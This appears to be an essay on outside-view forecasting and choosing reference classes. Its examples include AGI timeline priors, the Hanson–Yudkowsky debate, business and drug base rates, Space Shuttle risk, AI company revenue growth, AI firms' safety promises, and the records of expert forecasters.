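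The estimate also depended on how effort was measured. Davidson tried replacing calendar years with percentage increases in the total work done by AI researchers, or in the computing power used to develop the largest AI systems. His central estimate rose from 4% to 8% when he used researchers' work and to 15% when he used computing power. The next sixteen years were only a quarter as long as the 64 already spent, but research and computing were growing fast, so by those measures many more attempts lay ahead. Rescaling N can't remove this difference the way it could remove the one between years and months, because people who count years and people who count computing power disagree about what brings AGI closer.

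Davidson's overall estimate was 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. Davidson chose the initial weights by intuition, giving 30% to each of the three measures of effort and 10% to the possibility that AGI will never arrive.

With N = 300, the starting date matters much less than it does with Laplace's rule. Counting failures from 2000 instead of 1956 raises the estimate for 2036 only from 4.2% to 4.8%, compared with a rise from 20% to 43% under Laplace's rule. If we already expected AGI to take centuries, 64 years without it tell us little, and the chance for a single year falls only from 1/300 to 1/364. Davidson concluded that anyone who gives AGI much less than a 5% chance by 2036 must have thought it very hard from the start, and can't base that estimate mainly on the failures so far.

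Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the framework with diagrams. A commenter on the LessWrong version called the method useless because there is no clear-cut "first trial" and no sensible probability to give it. Nobody can observe the chance of success in 1956, but N also stands for the number of years until even odds, which people can at least discuss. The method also unrealistically assumes that the chance stays the same every year. When Davidson tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order, the yearly chances after a few decades were within a factor of two of the simple model's.

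A more serious weakness, which Davidson acknowledged, is that the method doesn't account for how close researchers are to succeeding. In 2021 he thought this made the near-term estimates too high, because the best AI systems were nowhere near AGI. Now it may make them too low. If we count every year to the end of 2026 as a failure, there are 70 failures, and the chance of AGI in the following ten years is 10/379, or 2.6%. The estimate has fallen by more than a third in six years, even though AI improved enormously in that time.

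### Reference class tennis

Two people who both take the outside view can reach opposite forecasts by choosing different classes of past cases. Robin Hanson argued about this for years with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on the risks of advanced AI.

The debate over this question began in 2005, in a mailing-list thread that Hanson started about inside and outside forecasts. Yudkowsky wrote that nothing in the past was similar enough to AI to support an outside view of when it would arrive. Hanson suggested collecting past predictions of events that their predictors said would be unprecedented, then checking how many came true and how long they took.

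Yudkowsky objected that Hanson must already have had a good idea of what such a class would show. Why not choose all predictions about technology, or all predictions by people whose names end in N? No existing source lists the cases, so whoever compiles them has to decide which ones count, and will more easily remember those that fit the expected answer. For Yudkowsky, an outside view was something a forecaster could get quickly, as the curriculum team could, by looking up or asking an expert what happened the last dozen times someone tried nearly the same thing.

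Hanson replied that people can do statistics on any set of cases. Excluding cases because of how they would change the result does cause bias, but he thought the inside view is so often bad that even a crude outside view usually improves on it. He cited the record of simple linear formulas against expert intuition.

Three years later, in *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson (2008) forecast the effects of advanced AI from four earlier jumps in growth, beginning with animal brains and ending with industry. He concluded that a single AI project was unlikely to take over the world, and warned readers to expect excuses for treating this case as an exception.

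In the dialogue *The Outside View's Domain* (Yudkowsky, 2008), Plato argues that life comes from death just as waking comes from sleep, and dismisses every objection as a biased inside view. His opponent asks why life isn't more like a candle, which burns out and stays out. When a case has many plausible classes, the opponent says, the outside view is probably weak. Two people who each find a different class "self-evident" have no way to settle the matter, but they might be able to test a disagreement about a mechanism. Engineers landed a spacecraft on the moon without a record of earlier moon landings, by calculating how its parts would behave.

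Plato has some good replies in the dialogue. If we let people reject a class because their case is different, every software manager will claim to have better programmers than the managers whose projects ran late. Arguing about mechanisms may also lead two people to agree on something false.

In *Parsing The Parable* (Hanson, 2008), Hanson denied that his outside view was the only one or that it overruled every inside view. He thought inside and outside views were usually of roughly equal value. He pointed out that uncertainty makes inside views less useful too. Modeling an unfamiliar process requires picking a few factors and guessing their values, and people can disagree about those choices as much as about which class of past cases to use.

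Yudkowsky (2010), in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, called these exchanges "reference class tennis" and described three rival classes for self-improving AI. The LessWrong user taw had grouped it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly never come true. Hanson had compared it to the rise of farming and industry. Yudkowsky, if forced to choose, would compare it to the origin of life and the change from evolution to human design. After the event, people could claim that any outcome had matched one of the classes. A sudden takeover by one AI would resemble the origin of life, faster growth across the whole economy would resemble farming, and no great change would resemble failed prophecies.

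Yudkowsky thought outside views were reliable when there are many similar past cases and the new case is as much like them as they are like each other. A student's next homework assignment meets this condition but AI does not, so experiments with homework can't show that forecasters should ignore arguments about how AI works. Yudkowsky also somewhat overstated the evidence about homework. He thought students could have predicted better just by asking when they finished last time, but in Buehler and colleagues' experiment with a computer exercise, predictions made that way would have been too late on average.

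In the comments, Hanson objected that he had never tried to end the discussion, and Yudkowsky agreed that Hanson usually didn't. Hanson described inside and outside views as two ends of a continuum. Outside views classify cases by surface features that people already know to be useful, while inside views rely on more internal concepts and longer chains of inference. He wanted both sides to compare the track records of their concepts, including Yudkowsky's "intelligence" and "self-improving". Yudkowsky preferred to list the past events without labels and ask how much we can learn from them about the new one.

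Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about which class to use when predicting whether aliens would be peaceful. Hanson took earlier contacts between peoples as the obvious class. Yudkowsky asked why the obvious outside view wasn't the trend toward more peaceful contact as technology advances, which would predict very peaceful aliens. He suspected that in such cases people search for a class that supports what they already believe, then present the result as an outside view.

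Yudkowsky is right about the homework experiments, and Kokotajlo later made much the same complaint. Whoever chooses a class of four jumps in growth has already made an inside-view judgement about which similarities matter. But this doesn't show that a causal argument is better. Hanson seems right that causal models involve the same kind of choice, and forecasters can dismiss almost any record by saying "this case is different".

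Still, a case sometimes does differ from the rest of its class. In the LessWrong discussion *Meta question here*, one participant said that nobody had predicted the fall of the Soviet Union and that the relevant reference classes gave it a low probability. Another, who described working in intelligence in the late 1980s, replied that colleagues had expected it within five years, or ten at most, because far more Soviet contacts wanted to defect or pass on information each year. This is one person's recollection, but a yearly rise like that is the kind of detail that could justify departing from a class.

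### Limiting the choice

To make it harder to choose a class because of the answer it gives, forecasters can write down what counts as a member, where they will look for cases and what counts as success before they collect any outcomes. Hanson's class of predictions about unprecedented events would be more convincing if someone who didn't know its purpose had compiled it from a fixed set of books. These precautions work less well for famous cases, because everybody already knows the outcomes.

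It also helps to report the answer from every plausible class, including those the forecaster finds unconvincing. Davidson's table is useful partly because anyone who disagrees with N = 300 can see what another value would imply. The spread between classes is not a confidence interval, though, because the forecaster may have left out the best class. The choice of class matters less if every class gives a similar answer, but when the answers are 1% and 18%, a single figure hides most of the uncertainty.

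When there are enough past cases, forecasters can compare classes by cross-validation, hiding each case in turn and forecasting it from the others. Suppose the four tram lines overran by 20%, 50%, 70% and 100%. Forecasting each one from the average of the other three misses by 33 percentage points on average. Using the 30% average for all rail projects misses by 35 points. Partial pooling, with k still at 4 but only three tram lines left to learn from, misses by 31. With four cases, these gaps are too small to show which class predicts better, but with fifty they might be enough. Forecasters who try dozens of classes should set some cases aside for a final test, because one class may do well in the earlier tests by luck.

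Forecasters can't run this test on AGI itself, but they can test the same method on other technologies. Davidson did something similar by using the method to estimate how many of ten ambitious technologies would arrive within a decade. If the estimate is far higher than anyone thinks plausible, N is probably too low. A stronger test would be to list technologies that researchers were pursuing in, say, 1950, apply the method using only what people knew then, and compare the forecast with the number that had arrived by 1970.

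## What does the record of a kind of organisation say about one organisation?

Organisations are a common subject for outside-view arguments, partly because governments and investors keep large records of them. Someone opening a restaurant may hear that half of new businesses close within five years, and someone investing in a drug company may hear that most drugs never reach patients. These averages are precise because they draw on thousands of cases, but they don't help much in forecasting one organisation if the cases differ widely.

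### Three base rates

The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that 79.6% of the private-sector establishments that opened in the United States in March 2013 were still open after one year, 50.6% after five and 34.7% after ten. Axios (2025) reported a five-year rate of 51.6% for businesses that opened in the year to March 2019. The five-year rate hardly changed, even though the newer group went through the pandemic.

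These figures count places of business, not companies. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics Frequently Asked Questions* explains that an establishment is born when it first has employees. The figures therefore include a chain's new branch as a new business and leave out a plumber who never hires anyone. Some closures also happen because the owner retires, not because the business failed.

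Survival also depends on the kind of business. After ten years, 50.5% of farming, forestry and fishing businesses were still open, but only 24.5% of those in mining, oil and gas. Older businesses are also less likely to close. About 20% of new businesses closed in their first year, but only about 8% of the remaining ones closed in their tenth. A business that has already lasted five years has a 69% chance of lasting another five (34.7/50.6), so its owner would be wrong to use the 50.6% five-year survival rate for new businesses.

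Businesses in the same class can also fail together. Between March 2015 and March 2016, when oil prices were low, 23% of the surviving mining, oil and gas businesses in the group closed. A bank that had lent to twenty of them could not treat the loans as independent risks.

The usual base rate for drugs is the share entering clinical trials that regulators eventually approve. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, counted 2,092 active ingredients that 18 large companies tested between 2006 and 2022. The US Food and Drug Administration approved 274 new drugs from these companies in the same period, a ratio of 13.1%. The paper's headline figure is 14.3% because it is an average of the companies' rates, which gives a company with 29 drugs as much weight as one with 234.

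An earlier analysis that Schuhmacher and colleagues cite covered 9,704 development programmes at 1,779 companies. It multiplied the chances of getting through each of the three phases of trials and then winning approval:

0.520 × 0.289 × 0.578 × 0.906 = 0.079, or 7.9%.

The two figures differ partly because the larger sample includes many small biotech firms. The earlier analysis also counted a drug separately for each disease it was meant to treat, while Schuhmacher and colleagues counted each ingredient once and stopped at its first approval. Their method has a weakness because drugs take eight to ten years to get from first trial to approval. Some of the 274 must therefore have entered trials before 2006, and some of the 2,092 were still in trials when the count ended.

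The paper gives approval rates ranging from 8.1% for AbbVie to 22.8% for Amgen. But its table lists 13 approvals from 95 ingredients for Amgen, which is 13.7%. By the table's counts, Novo Nordisk has the highest rate, with 6 approvals from 29 ingredients, or 20.7%.

Luck could explain even that large a gap between companies. If every company had the same 13.1% chance with each drug, we would expect about 11 approvals for AbbVie, which got 7, and about 4 for Novo Nordisk, which got 6. The chi-squared statistic, which measures how far counts depart from what equal chances would give, is 14.5 for the 18 companies, below the average of 17 that luck alone would produce.

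Drug approval rates seem to differ more between diseases than between companies. Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* gives rates of 19.1% for blood disorders, 4.7% for cancer and 4.5% for respiratory disease. Someone forecasting whether a new drug will be approved should probably look up the approval rate for its disease before the record of the company that makes it.

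Fast growth in sales is much rarer than survival or approval. *Bayes and Base Rates* (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2026) updates some figures from *The Base Rate Book*, an earlier collection by Michael Mauboussin, an investment researcher. It uses 18,897 five-year periods between 1950 and 2024 in which a US public company started with sales of $2 billion to $5 billion in 2024 dollars. Sales grew by 7.0% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 10.6 percentage points. About one company in a thousand grew by 55% to 60% a year. A company that goes bankrupt within five years has no five-year growth rate, so a company's prospects at the start of a period are probably a little worse than these figures.

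| Outcome | What counts as a case | Rate | How much cases differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still open after ten years | US place of business with employees, born in March 2013 | 34.7% | 24.5% to 50.5% by industry |
| Approved as a new drug | Active ingredient tested by one of 18 large companies | 13.1% | 8.1% to 20.7% by company, mostly luck |
| Sales grow 55% to 60% a year for five years | Five-year period for a US public company with sales of $2bn to $5bn | 0.1% | Average growth 7.0% a year, standard deviation 10.6 points |

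### The Space Shuttle

In January 1986 the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart just after launch, killing its crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the investigating commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman compared NASA estimates of the risk. Managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight. At that rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one. Working engineers thought the chance was closer to 1 in 100.

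Louis Ullian, the safety officer for the launch range, had studied earlier solid-fuel rockets, the type used for the Shuttle's two boosters. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature rockets, because the first few flights of a new design expose its errors. He thought NASA might get the failure rate slightly below 1 in 100 with special care in choosing and inspecting parts, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. Since each Shuttle had two boosters, its risk from booster failure was twice these figures.

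NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times before retiring it in 2011, and lost two vehicles, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003.

| Basis of the estimate | Chance of loss per flight | Expected losses in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 |
| Working engineers | 1 in 100 | 1.4 |
| Two boosters, each failing 1 time in 100 | 1 in 50 | 2.7 |
| Two boosters, each failing 1 time in 50 | 1 in 25 | 5.4 |
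| What happened | 1 in 68 | 2 |

If the managers had been right, the chance of losing two or more Shuttles would have been about one in a million. Two losses are too few to show whether 1 in 50 or 1 in 100 was the better estimate. The estimate from the rocket record was also right partly by luck. A booster destroyed Challenger, but Columbia broke up on its return because insulating foam had punctured its wing during launch, and Ullian's record of solid rockets contained no accidents of that kind.

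NASA officials knew about the record but rejected it because those rockets had carried no people. For a vehicle with a crew, they argued, the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". A crew is a good reason to want a safer rocket, but the rocket is only safer if somebody does something differently. Feynman had already allowed for extra care when he put the best achievable failure rate slightly below 1 in 100.

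The engineers were insiders too, and they arrived at roughly the right figure from the details, so this case only partly supports the outside view. Feynman suspected that managers either exaggerated the Shuttle's reliability to protect its funding or had almost no communication with their engineers. But engineers sometimes disagreed too. Those at the manufacturer put the main engines' chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, those at NASA's Marshall centre at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant at 1 or 2 in 100.

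Feynman made his own estimate from the engines' history. They had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 times in the first half and 3 in the second. The engineers were clearly fixing problems, but Feynman thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine runs for about 500 seconds on a mission, so one surprise in 250,000 seconds is a chance of about 1 in 500 per engine on each mission.

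Later NASA work suggests that even the engineers were too optimistic about the early flights. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used thirty years of experience to recalculate the risk in hindsight. The risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, and fell substantially only after the accidents had shown what needed fixing. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) reproduces Hamlin's figure of 1 in 12 for the first flight. One early analysis had put the risk at 1 in 35, and another at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000.

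Benjamin and colleagues also estimate that the real risk just before the Challenger disaster was about five times what a detailed analysis would have found at the time. Analysts add up the chances of the accidents they can think of, so they miss the rest, as Kahneman's curriculum team did. A record of past launches includes the accidents they miss. Between 1957 and 1999, 390 of 4,378 launches worldwide failed, or about 1 in 11, which is close to Hamlin's figure for the first Shuttle flight.

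### What a clean record proves

Before the Challenger disaster, NASA had flown 24 Shuttle missions without losing an orbiter. Officials treated this record as evidence that the Shuttle was safe, but 24 successful flights are only weak evidence of safety.

If each flight has a chance p of failure, the chance of n flights in a row without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record this long would have only a 5% chance of happening:

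(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so **p ≈ 3/n**.

For 24 flights, this gives 3/24, or 12.5% (the exact answer is 11.7%). The Shuttle's clean record was therefore compatible with losing one flight in every eight or nine. If the risk was 1 in 12 per flight, NASA had a 12% chance of completing 24 flights without a loss, which is lucky but not astonishing. To support the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 from flight records alone, NASA would have needed 300,000 flights without a loss, which would take more than 800 years at one flight a day.

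The same rule works for any organisation with a clean record. A surgical team that has done 60 operations without a death could still have a death rate of 5%. That figure is an upper bound. For a best guess, one can use Laplace's rule of succession, which would have given the 25th Shuttle flight a 1 in 26 chance of failure.

Both rules assume that every trial carries the same risk and that people count failures honestly. At NASA the second assumption was doubtful. On several earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the O-rings, the rubber seals between sections of the boosters, and officials had counted those flights as successes. On one flight the erosion reached a third of the way through the ring's radius. A ring in a test had failed only when cut three times as deep, so officials said they had a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the rings to erode at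 all. A new bridge with a crack a third of the way through a beam has no safety factor, even if it is still standing.

Inspectors also kept finding cracks in the engines' turbine blades, which the US aviation regulator would have counted as failures. Officials eventually counted only a completely broken blade as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Anyone judging an organisation by its clean record should therefore ask about near misses and whether the definition of failure has changed.

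### Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic

Mauboussin and Callahan had another kind of clean record, in which no company had ever succeeded. In autumn 2025 OpenAI projected that its revenue would grow from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $145 billion in 2029, or 108% a year for five years. None of the 18,897 periods in their data came close to that rate. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.016% on the chance of such growth. This is too low, because the data contain only 2,229 different companies, many of them counted repeatedly in overlapping periods. Counting each company once still raises the bound to only 0.13%.

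Others who looked at the record were just as doubtful. In April 2025 Battelle Media (2025) called a slightly lower projection "fantasy", pointing out that even Google had grown by only a little over 70% a year in the five years from 2003. That October, Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* listed seven US companies that had gone from about $10 billion in annual revenue to $100 billion in less than a decade or so. The fastest, Tesla and Meta, took seven years, and ByteDance, outside the United States, took five. Epoch AI found these cases mostly by questioning AI models and spot-checking the answers, so it may have missed some. OpenAI planned to do it in three years, and Epoch AI concluded from the outside view that it would "probably not" succeed.

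Growth then sped up. The usual measure is the run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. Anthropic's rose from $9 billion to a reported $65 billion in seven months. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned more than three times what it earned in all of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*.

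Superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy in past forecasting tournaments, had expected a combined run rate of $90 billion at the end of 2026. Todd (2026) points out in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the companies had reached $100 billion by July. The forecast was too low even though the superforecasters had not simply applied the base rate for large companies. It implied that revenue would triple during 2026, which is far outside anything in Mauboussin and Callahan's data.

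| Forecast | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: its revenue in 2025 | $12.7bn | About $13bn |
| OpenAI: its revenue in 2026 | About $30bn | $22.4bn in the first nine months |
| Superforecasters: run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90bn | $100bn by July |
| *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress: run rate of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38bn | About $65bn |
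| Todd: run rate of the leading AI companies, end of 2026 | $225bn | About $130bn for OpenAI and Anthropic in late October |

OpenAI's own short-range forecasts did well. FutureSearch reported the company's early expectation of $12.7 billion in sales for 2025, which was almost exactly right. The company's projection for 2026 requires only about $7.5 billion in the last quarter, and Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* gives its third-quarter sales as $10 billion. Unlike the Shuttle managers, people forecasting next year's sales see new figures every month, so they quickly learn whether they were wrong. Their short-range accuracy doesn't show that they can forecast five years ahead.

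People who reasoned from the details of AI may have missed in both directions. *AI 2027* predicted unusually fast progress but still underestimated revenue, while Todd may have overestimated it. His forecast still has a few weeks to run. In late October, OpenAI's revenue run rate was near $50 billion and Anthropic's was about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

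The combined totals are also less exact than they look, because Anthropic counts everything customers pay when they buy through a cloud provider, while OpenAI counts only its own share. This difference makes Anthropic look larger by comparison, but it can't explain a threefold rise within one year.

### Why the growth record misled

One reason is that sales growth has fat tails, meaning that extreme results are much more common than in a bell-shaped normal distribution. OpenAI's projection was about 9.5 standard deviations above average, which would be practically impossible if growth were normally distributed. But a normal distribution would also predict growth of 55% to 60% for only about 3 companies in a million, when the real figure is about 1 in 1,000. Mauboussin and Callahan point out this problem themselves. A standard deviation calculated mostly from ordinary companies is a poor guide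 to how fast an exceptional one can grow.

The more important reason is selection. People asked whether OpenAI would grow by 73% a year, rather than asking about a typical company with $13 billion in sales, because OpenAI was already tripling its revenue every year. Most of the companies in the reference class were mature businesses that had taken decades to reach that size, and few if any had ever grown as fast as OpenAI was growing when it joined the class.

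Some made-up numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose 1 company in 2,000 is of a rare type that has a 20% chance of keeping up extreme growth for five years, and the rest have no chance. The base rate is then 1 in 10,000, or 0.01%. Now suppose that 90% of the rare type triple their sales in a given year, but only 1 in 5,000 of the others do. If we see a company triple its sales, the odds that it belongs to the rare type rise from 1:1,999 to 4,500:1,999, a probability of about 69%. Its chance of keeping up the growth is 20% of that, or about 14%, up from 0.01% before we saw the year's sales.

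Mauboussin and Callahan recommended updating in this way. They mentioned ChatGPT's rapid adoption and OpenAI's growth of about 250% in 2025 as reasons to raise the odds, but didn't calculate a new probability. That calculation would have been hard to defend, because it depends on how often ordinary companies of that size triple their sales, and almost none ever have. Epoch AI found only three companies with more than $10 billion in revenue that had even doubled it in a year: Nvidia, Gilead Sciences and Cheniere Energy. Revenue at Gilead and Cheniere then levelled off and fell.

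Selection also affects what we can learn from the failure, since OpenAI and Anthropic are famous because they grew. According to You and Bye, every other company devoted to developing AI models had a run rate below $1 billion in the latest figures available to them, which date from late 2025 or 2026. A sceptic in 2023 who doubted that any given AI developer would soon earn $10 billion would have been right about nearly all of them. Base rates did badly for the two companies that mattered most. That is a serious problem for an investor or a government, but it isn't a sign that base rates do badly in general.

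It is too early to judge the long-range projections. If OpenAI earns another $10 billion in the last quarter of 2026, it will need to grow by about 65% a year to reach $145 billion in 2029, far less than the original 108%. Nvidia more than quadrupled its revenue in two years from a similar starting point. Anthropic's target of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028 also looks less strange than it would have a year ago. But Anthropic's growth slowed from more than 140% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. You and Bye calculate that the two companies' combined revenue would match the size of the world economy in about six years if it kept tripling every year. Growth has to slow eventually, and as it does, the record of large companies will become a better guide.

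### Do AI companies relax their safety promises?

People also use the record of organisations to predict how AI companies will behave. One common argument is that companies relax their safety promises when competition increases, so we shouldn't expect today's promises to last. To test this, we would need a list of promises and what happened to each, but there is little evidence so far.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments that the US government had begun collecting in 2023. The average score was a little over half, and the highest, OpenAI's, was 83%. On protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. But companies could get credit only for what they had made public, and they may have good reasons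 to keep their security secret. Scores from a single point in time also can't show whether companies keep fewer promises as competition grows.

Anthropic is the clearest example of a company changing its mind. Its 2023 safety policy committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures had not kept up. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause even if other developers did not. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. OpenAI had made a related change in 2025, when it said it might adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

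Both companies gave their competitors' behaviour as a reason for relaxing their promises, which is what the argument predicts. But two cases can't establish a rate. If companies in this position relaxed their promises only 22% of the time, there would still be a 5% chance that two chosen at random had both done so. These two weren't chosen at random, since a broken promise is more likely to make the news than a kept one. For example, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it introduced the stricter protections it had promised for more capable models, but people rarely mention this when arguing about whether its promises last. The two cases also aren't independent, since the companies compete with each other.

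A fairer test would start by listing every dated safety promise that AI companies have made, before checking any outcomes. Researchers could then record whether each company kept, weakened or strengthened its promise, and compare periods of stronger and weaker competition. For now, someone forecasting whether a particular promise will last may learn more from its wording than from the record. For example, OpenAI's policy describes when the company might relax it, so a forecaster can estimate how likely a rival is to create those conditions.

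## When have experts been right about the future, and when wrong?

When no useful record exists, people often ask experts. Experts have done well when they made the same kind of forecast often and soon learned whether they were right. They have done worse on rare events and on changes that take decades, where people may want their advice most.

### Tetlock's twenty-year test

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of expert forecasts and published it as *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He recruited 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, including journalists, economists and intelligence analysts. Over almost twenty years he asked them questions such as whether apartheid would end peacefully and whether Quebec would leave Canada. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) reports a total of about 29,000 predictions, while the blogger ayjay (2010)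 quotes 82,361. The larger figure probably counts each probability separately, since a typical question had three possible outcomes.

Tetlock asked experts to rate how likely each possible outcome was on a scale from 0 to 10. Jason Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, gives the example of whether a country's economy will grow by less than 1.75%, by 1.75% to 3.25%, or by more. Tetlock compared the experts' answers with those of mechanical rules. One rule gave every outcome the same chance, and others used base rates or assumed that recent trends would continue. As a group, the experts did little or no better than the equal-chance rule and worse than the rules that continued trends.

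An expert can score worse than the chimpanzee and still know a good deal. Suppose an expert gives one outcome an 80% chance and the other two 10% each. The expert's Brier score, the sum of the squared gaps between forecast and result for all three outcomes, is 0.06 if the favourite happens and 1.46 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The chimpanzee, which in effect gives each outcome a one-third chance, always scores 0.67. To match that, the expert's favourite has to happen 57% of the time. An expert who picks the right outcome half the time does much better than chance but still loses because of overconfidence, which Tetlock found to be common.

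Tetlock's experts did better than Berkeley undergraduates, who, as Collins points out in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, did horribly on the same task. Tetlock's evidence for the common claim that the experts were no better than newspaper readers came mainly from experts answering questions outside their own speciality, who were also well informed. General knowledge of world affairs seems to have helped, while further specialisation added little.

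The economist Bryan Caplan objected that Tetlock asked only hard questions. He argued that experts would have done well by comparison if some people had been able to forecast growth of a million per cent, which the form didn't allow. Collins thinks the objection is partly fair, but it doesn't explain why experts forecast less accurately than trend rules did on the same questions.

Some experts also did better than others. Tetlock borrowed the names "hedgehogs" for experts who explained most events with one big theory and "foxes" for those who combined many smaller ideas. The foxes were more accurate, which is why people now call a mixture of methods "foxy".

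### Practice and feedback

Kahneman spent much of his career showing that expert intuition fails, while the psychologist Gary Klein had studied fire commanders whose intuition worked well. They spent several years trying to find out where they disagreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that people can develop skilled intuition only if their environment is regular enough to contain reliable signs of what will happen next, and if they get enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those signs.

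Routine weather forecasting meets both conditions, which helps explain why weather forecasters are so well calibrated, though they predict temperature and rain better than hail. Kahneman and Klein think this unevenness is normal, and that an expert at one task may have no skill at a closely related one. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a company will sell more next year but not whether its shares are underpriced. An AI researcher gets quick feedback on experiments but very little on forecasts for the next decade.

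Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted.

Experts can't easily tell whether they have real skill. People feel confident when their evidence fits together, even if there is little of it or it all comes from one source. Kahneman and Klein therefore advise ignoring how sure an expert seems and asking instead how predictable the subject is and how the expert could have learned to predict it.

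In forecasting tournaments held after Tetlock's study of experts, some people consistently forecast events better than others did. Some have thought that Tetlock's experts failed because political events far ahead are impossible to forecast, but the tournament results suggest this is too strong as a general claim about politics. Most of the tournament questions concerned the following year or so, though, so the results are little evidence about forecasts for decades ahead.

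The two conditions also apply to intuition, but some experts can rely on a tested theory, which is better. An astronomer can predict a kind of eclipse that nobody alive has seen, because astronomers have tested the theory behind the prediction in other ways.

### Recessions

Economists get plenty of feedback on ordinary growth but very little on recessions. A country has a recession in about one year in eight, so someone who follows one economy for thirty years will see three or four recession years.

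*How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compares growth forecasts for 63 countries between 1992 and 2014 with actual growth. It counts any year in which a country's output fell as a recession, which gives 153 recessions and 1,153 other years. The table uses the average forecast of private economists, and its last column adds missed recessions to false alarms.

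| When economists made the forecast | Recessions forecast, out of 153 | False alarms | Wrong calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 156 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 157 |
| April of the year itself | 84 | 27 | 96 |
| October of the year itself | 118 | 33 | 68 |
| Someone who never forecasts a recession | 0 | 0 | 153 |

Until the year began, then, economists made slightly more wrong calls than someone who always forecast growth.

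This record is less damning than it looks, because each forecast was a single figure for growth. If a recession has a 12% or even a 30% chance, the best single figure is usually still positive. Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged this drawback of shrinkage. To judge the economists fairly, we would need to know what probability of recession they had in mind.

Forecasters' slowness to revise their forecasts is better evidence of a fault. In April of a recession year, the average forecast was still 2 percentage points too high. Forecasters also tended to follow one revision with another in the same direction. If they had fully taken in May's bad news, they would have had no reason to expect another cut in June. Looking only at recessions exaggerates this pattern, because even a perfect forecaster would mostly revise downwards in years that turned out badly, but An and colleagues found slow revisions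 in ordinary years too.

The economists' forecasts stayed too close to the status quo. They also missed booms, and even in December of a boom year their forecasts were about 1.5 points too low. An and colleagues suggest that economists may lack timely data or use models that can't produce big swings. Economists may also fear that a false alarm would hurt them more than a correct warning would help them. The International Monetary Fund's forecasts were almost identical to those of private economists, so consulting both added little information.

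### Limits to life expectancy

In 1928 Louis Dublin, a statistician at an American insurance company, estimated the lowest achievable death rates at each age. From these rates he calculated that life expectancy could rise no higher than 64.75 years. It was then about 57 in the United States. Non-Maori women in New Zealand had already reached 65.93 in 1921, but Dublin didn't have their figures.

Oeppen and Vaupel (2002), in *Broken Limits to Life Expectancy*, collected published ceilings on life expectancy. In 1990, for example, Jay Olshansky and colleagues wrote that without a breakthrough in slowing ageing, people aged 50 should not expect to live more than another 35 years on average. Japanese women passed that limit in 1996. The ceilings published from 1928 to 1990 lasted an average of five years before being passed.

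That average makes the experts look somewhat worse than they were. Oeppen and Vaupel compared each ceiling with the life expectancy of whichever country held the record, but Dublin had based his on American figures, and Americans didn't pass it until the 1940s. Still, he was wrong about what was possible. He assumed there would be no radical innovations and calculated the best that the medicine of 1928 might achieve. He had no biological mechanism that would stop death rates from falling further.

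Oeppen and Vaupel preferred to extend the trend. Women's life expectancy in the country where it was highest had risen by almost three months a year since 1840, from about 45 years to almost 85, and they calculated that it would reach 100 in about six decades if this continued. So far the rise has been slower. Their trend implies a record of about 90 in 2024, but life expectancy for Japanese women was about 87 that year. *Will life expectancy increase indefinitely by three months every year?* argues that the pace had never been constant. For instance, progress against heart disease raised life expectancy more slowly than earlier progress against infections.

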